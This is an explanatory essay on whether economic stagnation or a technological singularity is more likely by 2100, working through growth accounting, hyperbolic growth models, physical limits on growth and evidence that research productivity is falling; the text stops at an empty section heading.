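# Is economic stagnation more likely than a technological singularity?

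## What stagnation and singularity would mean

Economic stagnation and a technological singularity are opposite predictions about long-run growth. Stagnation is a lasting fall in the growth rate of output per person, from the long-run US average of about 2% a year towards zero. A technological singularity is a period in which machines improve machines so fast that technical progress is no longer limited to a human pace. Many people who expect a singularity also expect explosive economic growth, meaning growth of about 30% a year or more, ten times the recent world rate.

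Steady growth of 2% a year lies between stagnation and singularity, but there are reasons to doubt that it can last. Karnofsky calculated in *This Can't Go On* that after 8,200 years at this rate, the world economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, while the galaxy probably holds fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth therefore has to slow at some point, though this calculation doesn't tell us whether it will slow this century. A shortage of researchers could slow it sooner. Davidson (2021) observed in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for some 80 years, while growth per person has only held constant. As population growth slows, the supply of new researchers will slow too, and economic growth should fade. AI that could do research in place of people would remove that shortage and might push growth far above its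 old rate. Davidson judged both fading growth and this acceleration plausible.

### Where the two ideas come from

Economists have predicted stagnation since Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) traces these predictions from Malthus through the *Limits to Growth* computer models of 1972, which produced scenarios of overshoot and falling living standards, to the economists Robert Gordon and Lawrence Summers. Gordon argues that fundamental inventions are becoming rarer, while Summers feared a long shortage of demand after the recession that began in 2008. The proposed causes of stagnation have little in common, so AI could address some more easily than others. It might supply the inventions Gordon thinks are becoming rarer, but it has no obvious power to make people spend.

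The idea of runaway machine progress goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose best-known statement of it is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Many quotations leave out the end of that sentence, but *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* restores Good's proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

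The word "singularity" comes from a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. They had discussed ever-accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress, only faster. Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological singularity*, considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches.

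### How economists measure growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, here adjusted for inflation. GDP divided by the hours people work is labour productivity. Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, or because the same workers and equipment produce more than before. Growth accounting separates these causes. It weights the growth of capital (machines, buildings, software) by α, the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and weights the growth of hours by labour's share, 1 − α. Whatever is left over is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technology and efficiency:

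growth of GDP = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of hours + growth of TFP

The weights assume that competition pays each input what one more unit of it would add to output.

Suppose GDP grows by 3% in a year, the capital stock by 3% and hours by 1%, and capital earns a third of national income, roughly its historical share. Capital then contributes 1 percentage point of GDP growth and labour two thirds of a point. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Labour productivity grows by 2%, which is GDP growth minus the growth in hours.

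If the same country builds data centres so fast that its capital stock grows by 6%, GDP growth rises to 4% with no change in TFP. As long as machines need workers beside them, such a boom runs into diminishing returns, and lasting growth in output per hour has to come from TFP. TFP is the hardest of these quantities to interpret because it is a remainder. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond calls it a catch-all that mixes new technology with better institutions and anything else that makes inputs more effective.

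### From near zero to 30% a year

A quantity growing at a constant rate g doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 350 years | 1.05 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7 years | 11 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |

The top row is effectively stagnation, because a person could live a whole life without noticing growth. US output per person has grown at 2% a year for about 150 years, which makes each generation clearly richer than its parents. Rates between 3% and 10% would be a large acceleration for a rich country, but not an explosion. China sustained around 10% while it caught up with richer countries, but Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation points out that it started from a much lower base and could copy what already existed elsewhere. No economy has sustained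 30%.

Stagnation refers to growth in output per person, whereas the 30% threshold refers to growth in total output. The difference hardly matters at 30% growth, but it is important near zero. For example, if GDP grows by 0.5% a year while the population shrinks by 0.5%, output per person still rises by about 1%.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

All the rates in the table are constant, so the growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Suppose an economy doubles in 32 years, then again in 16, then 8, then 4, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. However many of these times are added together, the total never exceeds 64 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. After 60 years the economy is 16 times its original size. About three weeks before the end of year 64 it is 1,024 times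 its original size, and at the end of that year its size in the equation is infinite.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use an equation for technology that covers this case and its opposite. With a constant c for the starting speed, and applied here to the size of an economy Y, it is

dY/dt = c · Y^(1+φ)

where dY/dt is the amount added per unit of time. The growth rate, dY/dt divided by Y, is therefore c · Y^φ, and everything depends on φ. If φ is zero, the growth rate never changes. If φ is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and Y becomes infinite at the date 1/(cφY₀^φ), where Y₀ is the starting size. If φ is negative, growth slows towards zero.

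Three economies that start out growing at about 1.6% a year (c = 1/64, Y₀ = 1) diverge widely depending on φ. With φ = 1, the first three doublings take 32, 16 and 8 years. With φ = 0, each takes 44 years. With φ = −1, they take 64, 128 and 256 years. In this equation the sign of φ separates stagnation from singularity, which is the best reason for treating them as a single question. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues restate Good's argument in these terms in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Progress slows if each improvement in a machine's capability is harder to achieve than the last, unless machines that help with research more than make up for the difficulty, in which case progress accelerates.

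The sign is hard to determine from the early years. After two decades, the three economies are growing at about 2.3%, 1.6% and 1.2%, and a recession or a boom could easily hide the differences.

No real quantity becomes infinite. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, dated infinite population to Friday 13 November 2026. The projection soon went off track, as David Roodman recounted for the funder Open Philanthropy, because population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year and then fell by half. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) therefore treats infinity as a benchmark for an economy that might follow such a curve for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. Aghion and his co-authors also describe a milder acceleration, "Type I", in which the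 growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. They read Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity around 2045 as this kind, and Vinge's as the kind that reaches infinity.

### Capabilities, research and GDP

People who talk about an explosion may mean that AI capabilities will explode, that scientific and technical research will, or that GDP will. Good moved between the first two. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, after which "all the problems of science and technology" would pass to machines. Good (1962) predicted an "explosive development in science". Neither prediction is about GDP growth, and inferring GDP growth from either requires further assumptions.

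Aghion and colleagues show what those assumptions are by dividing all work into cognitive and physical tasks. If an AI improves its own cognitive ability according to the equation above, with φ greater than zero, its intelligence grows without bound in finite time. Output may not, because production also takes physical work. If that work is essential, even unlimited intelligence can raise output only by a limited amount. For example, building a bridge from a flawless design still requires steel and time for the concrete to set.

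A superintelligent system could, however, invent better ways of doing the physical work. Output would explode by this route if productivity in physical tasks kept rising with machine intelligence, but not if natural laws capped that productivity. In a power station, for example, thermodynamics limits how much of a fuel's heat any engine can turn into work, however clever its designer. So the disagreement is largely about how much physical processes can still be improved, which general arguments about intelligence cannot settle.

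Computing is a historical precedent for a large technological gain without faster growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. US growth stayed close to 2% throughout. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains why with an example. Computers can invert a matrix (a grid of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. This is good evidence that an enormous gain in one input can leave overall growth almost unchanged, but weaker evidence about machines that also decide what to compute.

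Experts have long disagreed on that last case. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, yet he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus disagrees, and thinks productivity should accelerate greatly if computers can duplicate people. Hammond's view is closer to Simon's. He expects an intelligence explosion and faster science, but struggles to imagine GDP growing at 30% a year for any length of time, partly because GDP counts goods at the price people will pay. A quadrillion dollars' worth of diamonds from another planet would lose nearly all its value on arrival, because diamonds would then be as common as sand.

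GDP could also grow explosively without an intelligence explosion. In their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even if the machines never improved. If each robot can build one copy of itself a year, the robot population doubles every year. The effects of automating only research are less certain, because growth may stay bounded if another part of the research process can't be sped up.

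The definitions of stagnation and singularity do not exclude each other. AI could far exceed human capabilities while output per person barely rose, though this would be strange and would require very tight limits on everything except thought.

### The threshold and the date

The 30% threshold is a convention. Davidson chose it because it is about ten times the current world growth rate, while Nordhaus uses a threshold of 20% in his calculations. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calls any hyperbolic growth "explosive", whatever its current rate. By that definition, the economy with doublings of 32, 16 and 8 years is explosive from its first day because its growth is hyperbolic, even though its annual growth stays below 10% for 53 years and below 30% for more than 59.

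The answer also depends on the date. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which hard-to-automate tasks hold back the rest. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their work implies that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The same model therefore suggests no singularity by 2040 but a possible one in the next century. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. At that rate the economy would double in under six years, faster than China's did at 10%, but growth would still be well below the 30% or more that Bayesian Investor expects by that year.

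Several outcomes other than stagnation and singularity are possible. Growth might stay near 2%, or settle at 5%. Karnofsky adds collapse, in which the economy never recovers from a catastrophe. *This can go on pt 1*, a reply to him, describes a "simmer" in which growth drops to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year and continues for 25,000 years. That would be stagnation on the scale of a human lifetime, although at 0.5% the economy would still double about every 140 years.

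Explosive growth could also end in stagnation. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would hit the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would hit it within 20 years. Some kind of slowdown over thousands of years is close to certain on any view, so asking which outcome is more likely makes sense only with an end date. Davidson uses 2100, while the dispute over Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario is about 2040.

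## The long record of economic growth and what it predicts

We can't tell from two decades of growth whether φ is positive, but we might be able to from several thousand years. In the long-run data that Davidson uses, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. The growth rate took more than 6,000 years to rise tenfold, then only about 500 to do so again. But output per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years with no sign of speeding up. Output would explode this century if the world trend continued, but not if the US trend did. Which trend is the better guide depends on what caused the acceleration and whether that cause still operates.

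### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation is a feedback loop between people and ideas, which Kremer (1993) modelled in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a million go on to use it. More people produce more inventions, better farming feeds more people, and the larger population invents even faster.

In the model, every person has the same small chance of inventing something. Technology A then grows at the rate g × p, where p is the population and g is research productivity per person. Land is fixed, so extra people push income down: income per person is A / p^λ, where λ is the weight of land in production. Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that population grows whenever income rises above subsistence, until income is back where it started. Income can stay constant only if p^λ grows as fast as A, so population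 must grow 1/λ times as fast as technology:

growth rate of population = (g / λ) × p

If λ is a third, which Kremer considers generous, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people. The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic equation with φ = 1.

Kremer compared this with population estimates going back a million years. In 10,000 BCE, the world's population was about 4 million and grew by 0.0045% a year. In 1800, it was 900 million and grew by about 0.6% a year, and in the 1960s it was 3 billion and grew by 2% a year. On average, each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another before 1500, those with more land, and so larger initial populations, had faster technological change. Findings by the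 economists Ashraf and Galor support the Malthusian half of the loop. They found that between the years 1 and 1500, better technology and richer land made populations denser but had no significant effect on living standards.

### Roodman's model

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits a similar equation to world GDP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion. Roodman estimates φ at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which means each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

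The main innovation of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) is its treatment of chance. In its model, random shocks hit the economy at every moment, and their effects carry forward. A plague, for example, shrinks the economy, which slows invention and delays everything that follows. The paper shows 20 alternative histories generated this way, all starting in 10,000 BCE. Growth explodes by 3000 BCE in one of them, but still hasn't by 5000 CE in others.

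When Roodman's model starts instead from the actual economy of 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a 50% chance that growth passes the 30% threshold by 2043. The 95% range covers uncertainty about the numbers in the equation, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. The model also puts the chance that growth never explodes at 1 in 10⁶⁹, which is more certainty than anyone should have about the economy.

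Still, the equation has a basis in ordinary growth theory. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Suppose that in one generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, reinvestment is four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first. Growth doesn't accelerate this way in textbook models because labour and technology are assumed to grow at fixed rates, whatever the economy produces.

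### How the loop broke

For labour, that assumption became realistic during the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that comes as countries grow richer. Davidson dates the break to about 1880 in the leading economies, after which higher output no longer led to more people. Worldwide, average births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to respond to higher income, so income rises above subsistence once technology advances fast enough. Parents who are rich enough then choose smaller families, which weakens the feedback between population and technology. The old relation between population size and population growth no longer holds. With more than 8 billion people alive, it would imply population growth of over 4% a year, but the actual rate is about 1%.

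Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes what went missing. Industrial economies turned their extra output into machines, which could do people's work but couldn't invent anything, whereas the extra people of earlier centuries could. (AI that does research might restore the link.)

Roodman's equations show how much depends on this link. Each input that grows when output grows adds its weight in production to a total, and growth accelerates if the total is above 1. In his example, people, capital and skills weigh 0.3 each, and land, which can't grow, has the remaining 0.1. Technology adds 1/β, where β measures how fast research gets harder as technology advances. Roodman derives a β of about 4 from US data since 1930, so technology adds 0.25. The total is 1.15, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If population doesn't grow with output, the total drops to 0.85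 and growth settles down.

However, the result is sensitive to β. At a β of 1.5, which Roodman uses elsewhere for illustration, the total without people is still about 1.27, so growth should have kept accelerating after 1880. The demographic transition therefore explains the end of the acceleration only if research gets harder quickly.

It also doesn't explain why US growth has been so steady. Davidson attributes the steadiness to two trends that roughly cancelled out: the number of researchers kept rising, but so did the number needed for each advance. Roodman finds the steadiness harder to explain than the earlier acceleration. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person grew by about 1.7% a year throughout. If population drives growth, that fall should have had some effect on growth in output per person. Roodman therefore leaves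 open whether steady growth is permanent or a pause of a century or two.

### Has growth already peaked?

World GDP grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% in the 2010s. The economy doubled roughly three times in between. In earlier periods, according to the available estimates, growth had always been faster after three doublings.

Much of this peak came from population growth, which was highest in the 1960s. It added about 2 percentage points to world growth then and adds about 1 now. Another part came from Japan and Western Europe, which were catching up with the United States after World War II and could do so only once. Neither change means that technology at the frontier is advancing more slowly. The peak is good evidence that the old acceleration has stopped, but weaker evidence that output per person is heading for stagnation.

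Magnus Vinding argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that technology is slowing as well. His evidence on hardware ends around 2021, and parts of it are now more outdated than others.

Vinding expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end within a few years. It has slowed, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of a denser generation of chips in late 2025. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, so Vinding is right that this source of progress will run out, though later than he expected. Roodman replies that each improvement costs more, but the world also has more to spend on it than ever.

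Vinding's second item is the ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, whose performance fell behind its old exponential trend after about 2010. It was still behind in November 2025, when the fastest machine, El Capitan in California, was roughly 70 times slower than the 1993 to 2013 trend implies. But the ranking has become a poor measure of the world's computing power because technology companies leave most of their AI data centres off it.

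He also dismissed the rapid growth of computation in the largest AI training runs, which seemed to have stopped after 2018 and which he thought too expensive to continue. But the growth continued, and the largest models of 2025 took well over a thousand times as much computation to train as those of 2018.

Limits on efficiency are his most durable evidence, because they come from physics. Electric motors and pumps already turn about 90% of their energy into useful work, and the best solar panels convert over 40% of the light that reaches them, so none of these can become ten times more efficient. Other technologies have much more room to improve. A heat pump working across a difference of 10°C could in theory deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, but current ones deliver about four. Crushing rock is only about 1% efficient. An economy can also keep building more motors even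 if it can't make them any better.

### Poor data and the choice of curve

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so figures for that period are estimates. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a one-off jump in the growth rate around that time fits the data at least as well. Income figures are no better. Roodman relies on Angus Maddison's estimates, and Asterisk's *GDP* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark describing those from before 1820 as fictions.

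Some of the estimates were also made in ways that build in the pattern people look for in them. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, using a series by the economist Brad De Long. But De Long calculated early incomes from population growth, with a formula based on 19th- and 20th-century data. Roodman avoids that formula but fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population.

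To test the effect of such errors, Roodman lowered all his figures by their estimated uncertainty, which is largest for the oldest dates, and then raised them by the same amount. The median date moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. This suggests that errors in a single direction matter little, but it doesn't test errors that differ from one date to the next. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, conceded that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration between then and 1500. He still prefers a continuous curve because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better. Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether φ equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to a singularity. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in bursts.

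The choice of series and period moves the date much further:

| Data | Year the fitted curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE (Roodman) | 2047 |
| The same, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| The same, ending in 2000, De Long's figures | 2022 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (Roodman) | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 (Roodman) | 2060 |
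| World population from 10,000 BCE (Roodman) | 2175 |
| World population up to 1960 (von Foerster) | 2026 |

The earliest of these dates, 2022, passed without an explosion in growth. Adding data from 2000 to 2019 made Roodman's predicted date 16 years later, a delay almost as long as the period added.

The clearest problem for the curve is that recent growth is too slow. A hyperbola reaches infinity after 1/(φ × current growth rate) years. With φ at 0.55, reaching infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026. The world economy grows by about 3%. If the curve were restarted from 3% growth in 2019, it would reach infinity around 2080. Roodman found a similar mismatch when he predicted each date from earlier data alone. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of his predictions, and every figure since 1990 was low relative to them. Vinding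 takes this as a sign that the model fits worse over time, and the years since 2019 support his view.

Other curves predict very different futures. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes history as three periods, each with a steady growth rate. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years once industry fully takes over. This model fits past output with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, though it has more adjustable parameters. Growth in each period was over a hundred times faster than in the one before, so Hanson suggested that in the next period the economy might double in about two weeks.

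That is a lot to infer from so few transitions, and the model's predictions have been poor since. If the industrial period had lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next growth mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. In the model, industry's 6.3-year doubling time should have become dominant around 2020, but at 3% growth the economy takes 23 years to double.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the opposite conclusion from modern data. They find that TFP rises by a constant amount each year, whereas standard theory assumes a constant percentage. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 1.5 a year, it grows by 1.5% at first but by only 0.75% when it reaches 200, 67 years later. This is the hyperbolic equation with φ = −1, so the growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. However, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the yearly gain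 increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and the curve does not rule out another increase.

### Why 2% growth can't last

These curves all extrapolate from the past, whereas Karnofsky starts from the physical limits on the economy. He calculates that 2% growth can't last 8,200 years, because the economy would then be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as today's and the galaxy has only about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Each atom would have to support several economies of the present size. To estimate the number of atoms, he divides a high estimate of the galaxy's mass, 4.5 trillion suns of 2 × 10³⁰ kg each, by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest there is. Atoms in other galaxies would be out of reach, because even light couldn't leave the Milky Way in 8,200 years.

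Value can grow without using more matter, though, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky replies to this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with a deliberately absurd case. Suppose one second of bliss were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person who felt that bliss for a whole year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would still reach that level in 9,150 years. He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only about 116 years. A tenfold error in any other limit would shift the date by the same amount, so the conclusion depends little on the exact limit. Karnofsky says this isn't a mathematical proof, since people might come to value something almost infinitely.

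The present growth rate could therefore end in any of Karnofsky's three ways: stagnation, an explosion that runs into the limits, or a collapse, for example after a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. An explosion and a collapse can also occur together in Roodman's equations. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output exploded, exhausted the resources and fell to zero.

Karnofsky doubts that stagnation is the most likely of the three, because growth has accelerated over history. But that argument depends on the long trend, and the feedback loop that drove the trend has broken. Growth of 2% a year would make the economy of 2100 about 4.3 times its present size, far below any limit in the calculation. The calculation is consistent with growth fading by 2060 or lasting another 5,000 years.

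## Why research yields less per researcher

The limit Karnofsky calculated is thousands of years away, but a shortage of new ideas could slow growth this century. If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would fade at a rate that depends mainly on β, the measure of how fast research gets harder.

### The idea production function

Economists describe the search for ideas with an idea production function. Let A be the level of technology, which TFP is supposed to measure, and S the amount of research effort. Then

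growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (unrelated to the λ in Kremer's model) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers advance technology twice as fast. If it is less than 1, some of them are chasing the same discoveries and the gain is smaller.

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time technology doubles, and if β is 3, it falls to an eighth with each doubling. With a fixed number of researchers, this is the hyperbolic equation again, with φ equal to −β.

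Paul Romer's 1990 model, which attributes long-run growth to research by profit-seeking firms, sets β to 0, so it implies that growth speeds up as the number of researchers rises. But the number of US scientists and engineers in research rose about fivefold between 1950 and 1987, and growth didn't speed up. In 1995 Charles Jones allowed β to be positive. In his version, research still produces growth, but a constant growth rate requires ever more researchers. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because the supply of researchers ultimately depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

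### How research productivity has fallen

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines individual products, firms and the whole US economy to see how large β is. It defines research productivity as a technology's percentage growth divided by the number of effective researchers working on it.

Bloom and his co-authors count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the going wage for scientists, so an effective researcher is a unit of spending rather than a person. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives an example. If an industry spends $20 million when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million when a scientist earns $80,000, it has 1,000 effective researchers both times, even if half of the money pays for equipment.

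The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for half a century, but sustaining that growth in 2014 took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 7% a year, or by half every ten years.

Between 1969 and 2009, yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5% a year, while the research directed at them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. In medicine, each additional year of life saved took a growing number of clinical trials and published articles. Firms needed more and more research to achieve the same percentage growth in sales, staff or market value. Other economists have since found the same in China and Germany.

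β equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology, so we can calculate it from these figures. For a crop whose research grew sixfold in 40 years, productivity fell by about 4.5% a year while yields grew by 1.5%, so β is about 3. For chips, research productivity fell faster, but β is only about 0.2 because the technology improved much faster than crop yields.

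Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 for the whole US economy between 1930 and 2015, not far from the 4 that Roodman derived. Their estimate assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for duplication by setting λ to ¾, and therefore lowers β to 2.4.

### When research effort stops growing

Growth can stay constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. That gives the central result of semi-endogenous growth:

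growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of research effort / β

If β is 3.1 and λ is 1, research effort must grow by 3.1% a year, doubling every 22 years, for TFP to grow by 1% a year. Economists can't easily separate β from λ because different pairs of values can fit data from a period of steady growth about equally well. For example, if effort grows by 4% a year, the equation gives TFP growth of 1.29% when β is 3.1 and λ is 1, and 1.25% when β is 2.4 and λ is ¾.

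Between 1930 and 2015, US research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year, much faster than the population, because a growing share of workers and income went into research. That share can't rise forever, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. If the population grows by 1% a year, total factor productivity would grow by about 0.3% a year. Investment in capital adds roughly half as much again, so output per person would grow by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the long-run US rate.

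Suppose instead that research effort stops growing altogether. If TFP is growing at a rate g when that happens, and λ is 1, then t years later its growth rate is

g / (1 + β × g × t)

If TFP growth starts at 1% a year and β is 3.1, it halves in about 32 years (42 if β is 2.4) and halves again about 65 years later. Growth never reaches zero and technology has no ceiling, but each doubling takes far longer than the last. TFP would take about 244 years to double and another 2,100 to double again, whereas at a steady 1% a year every doubling takes 70 years.

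### A shrinking population

The number of researchers could also fall. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) points out that women in rich countries have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep a population constant without immigration. In the 2019 figures it uses, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.4 in Japan, and all three have fallen since. World population is still growing, but most research happens in countries with low birth rates.

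In Jones's model, as in Kremer's, anyone may find new ideas, so research effort shrinks with the population. If the population falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to what today's population could do in 100 years. Technology therefore approaches a ceiling, the level a constant population would reach after a century. Any steady decline leads to a ceiling, though a slower decline leads to a higher one.

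In Jones's example, total factor productivity is growing by 1% a year when the population starts to shrink by 1% a year. Living standards level off 60% to 90% above today's, depending on λ. If β is 0, they still level off, but at 170% above today's. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" outcome because living standards stagnate while the population dwindles. He also models policies that raise birth rates, and finds that a society that adopts them too late can get stuck on the declining path even if it then does what is best for its members.

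The table compares a shrinking research effort with the cases above. TFP starts at 1% growth in every row, and λ is 1.

| Research effort | β | TFP growth after 50 years | TFP growth after 100 years | TFP after 100 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
| Constant | 1 | 0.67% | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| Constant | 3.1 | 0.39% | 0.24% | 1.6 |
| Grows 3.1% a year | 3.1 | 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
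| Shrinks 1% a year | 3.1 | 0.27% | 0.12% | 1.4 |

After a century, the projection for a shrinking population is only modestly below the one for a constant population, at 1.4 against 1.6. So for this century, whether research effort keeps growing at its old rate matters more than whether it levels off or declines. All of these projections assume that people do the research and that β keeps its 20th-century value.

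### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Many critics accept the data but dispute the benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why the benchmark should be constant percentage growth. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that the data mainly refute Romer's assumption that a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. If that assumption was never reasonable, data that contradict it are not evidence of decline.

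Clancy illustrates the dispute with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, total US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, although research on the yields of particular crops grew. Corn yields started at about 100 bushels per acre and rose by about 1.5 bushels each year. The annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1% because the same gain was added to a larger harvest. Research had become less productive by the standard of Bloom and his co-authors, but was as productive as before by the critics' standard.

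In the idea production function, β is 1 when constant effort produces constant absolute gains. Judging by absolute gains, as the critics do, therefore changes the conclusion for any technology with a β below 1. Chips are the clearest example. A chip now has millions of times as many transistors as in 1971, so the absolute gain per researcher has risen enormously even though the percentage gain has fallen 18-fold.

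Across the US economy as a whole, each researcher's contribution has fallen even in absolute terms, because β is well above 1. Research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s. With β at 3.1, that corresponds to technology about 2.7 times as advanced, so the same percentage growth now adds about 2.7 times as much each year. Divided among 23 times as many researchers, that is about an eighth as much per researcher as in the 1930s.

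The choice of standard also doesn't affect a forecast of growth rates. If researchers add a constant amount each year, percentage growth falls whether or not anyone calls this ideas getting harder to find.

Another objection is that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that improving a horse may well get harder, but people then invent the car. This objection is weaker for health, where research productivity fell even though the data cover antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy together. It is also weaker for firms, which can switch to a new technology whenever that is more profitable. But firms' sales also depend on the size of their markets and many other things besides research.

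TFP growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to research. The economist Dietrich Vollrath attributes much of the US slowdown since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving less often for work. If he is right, research productivity has fallen less than it appears to have, and the true β is lower than 3.1.

Clancy therefore also looks at evidence from science itself. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of science Nobel Prizes went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half today, but a growing backlog of work that deserves a prize could also explain the change. The information scientist Staša Milojević counted distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles to measure how many ideas scientists are exploring. The number grew through the 20th century but has fallen since 2005. Each measure is weak, but Clancy finds few exceptions to the pattern that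 progress at a constant percentage rate takes more and more research.

### Patents per research dollar

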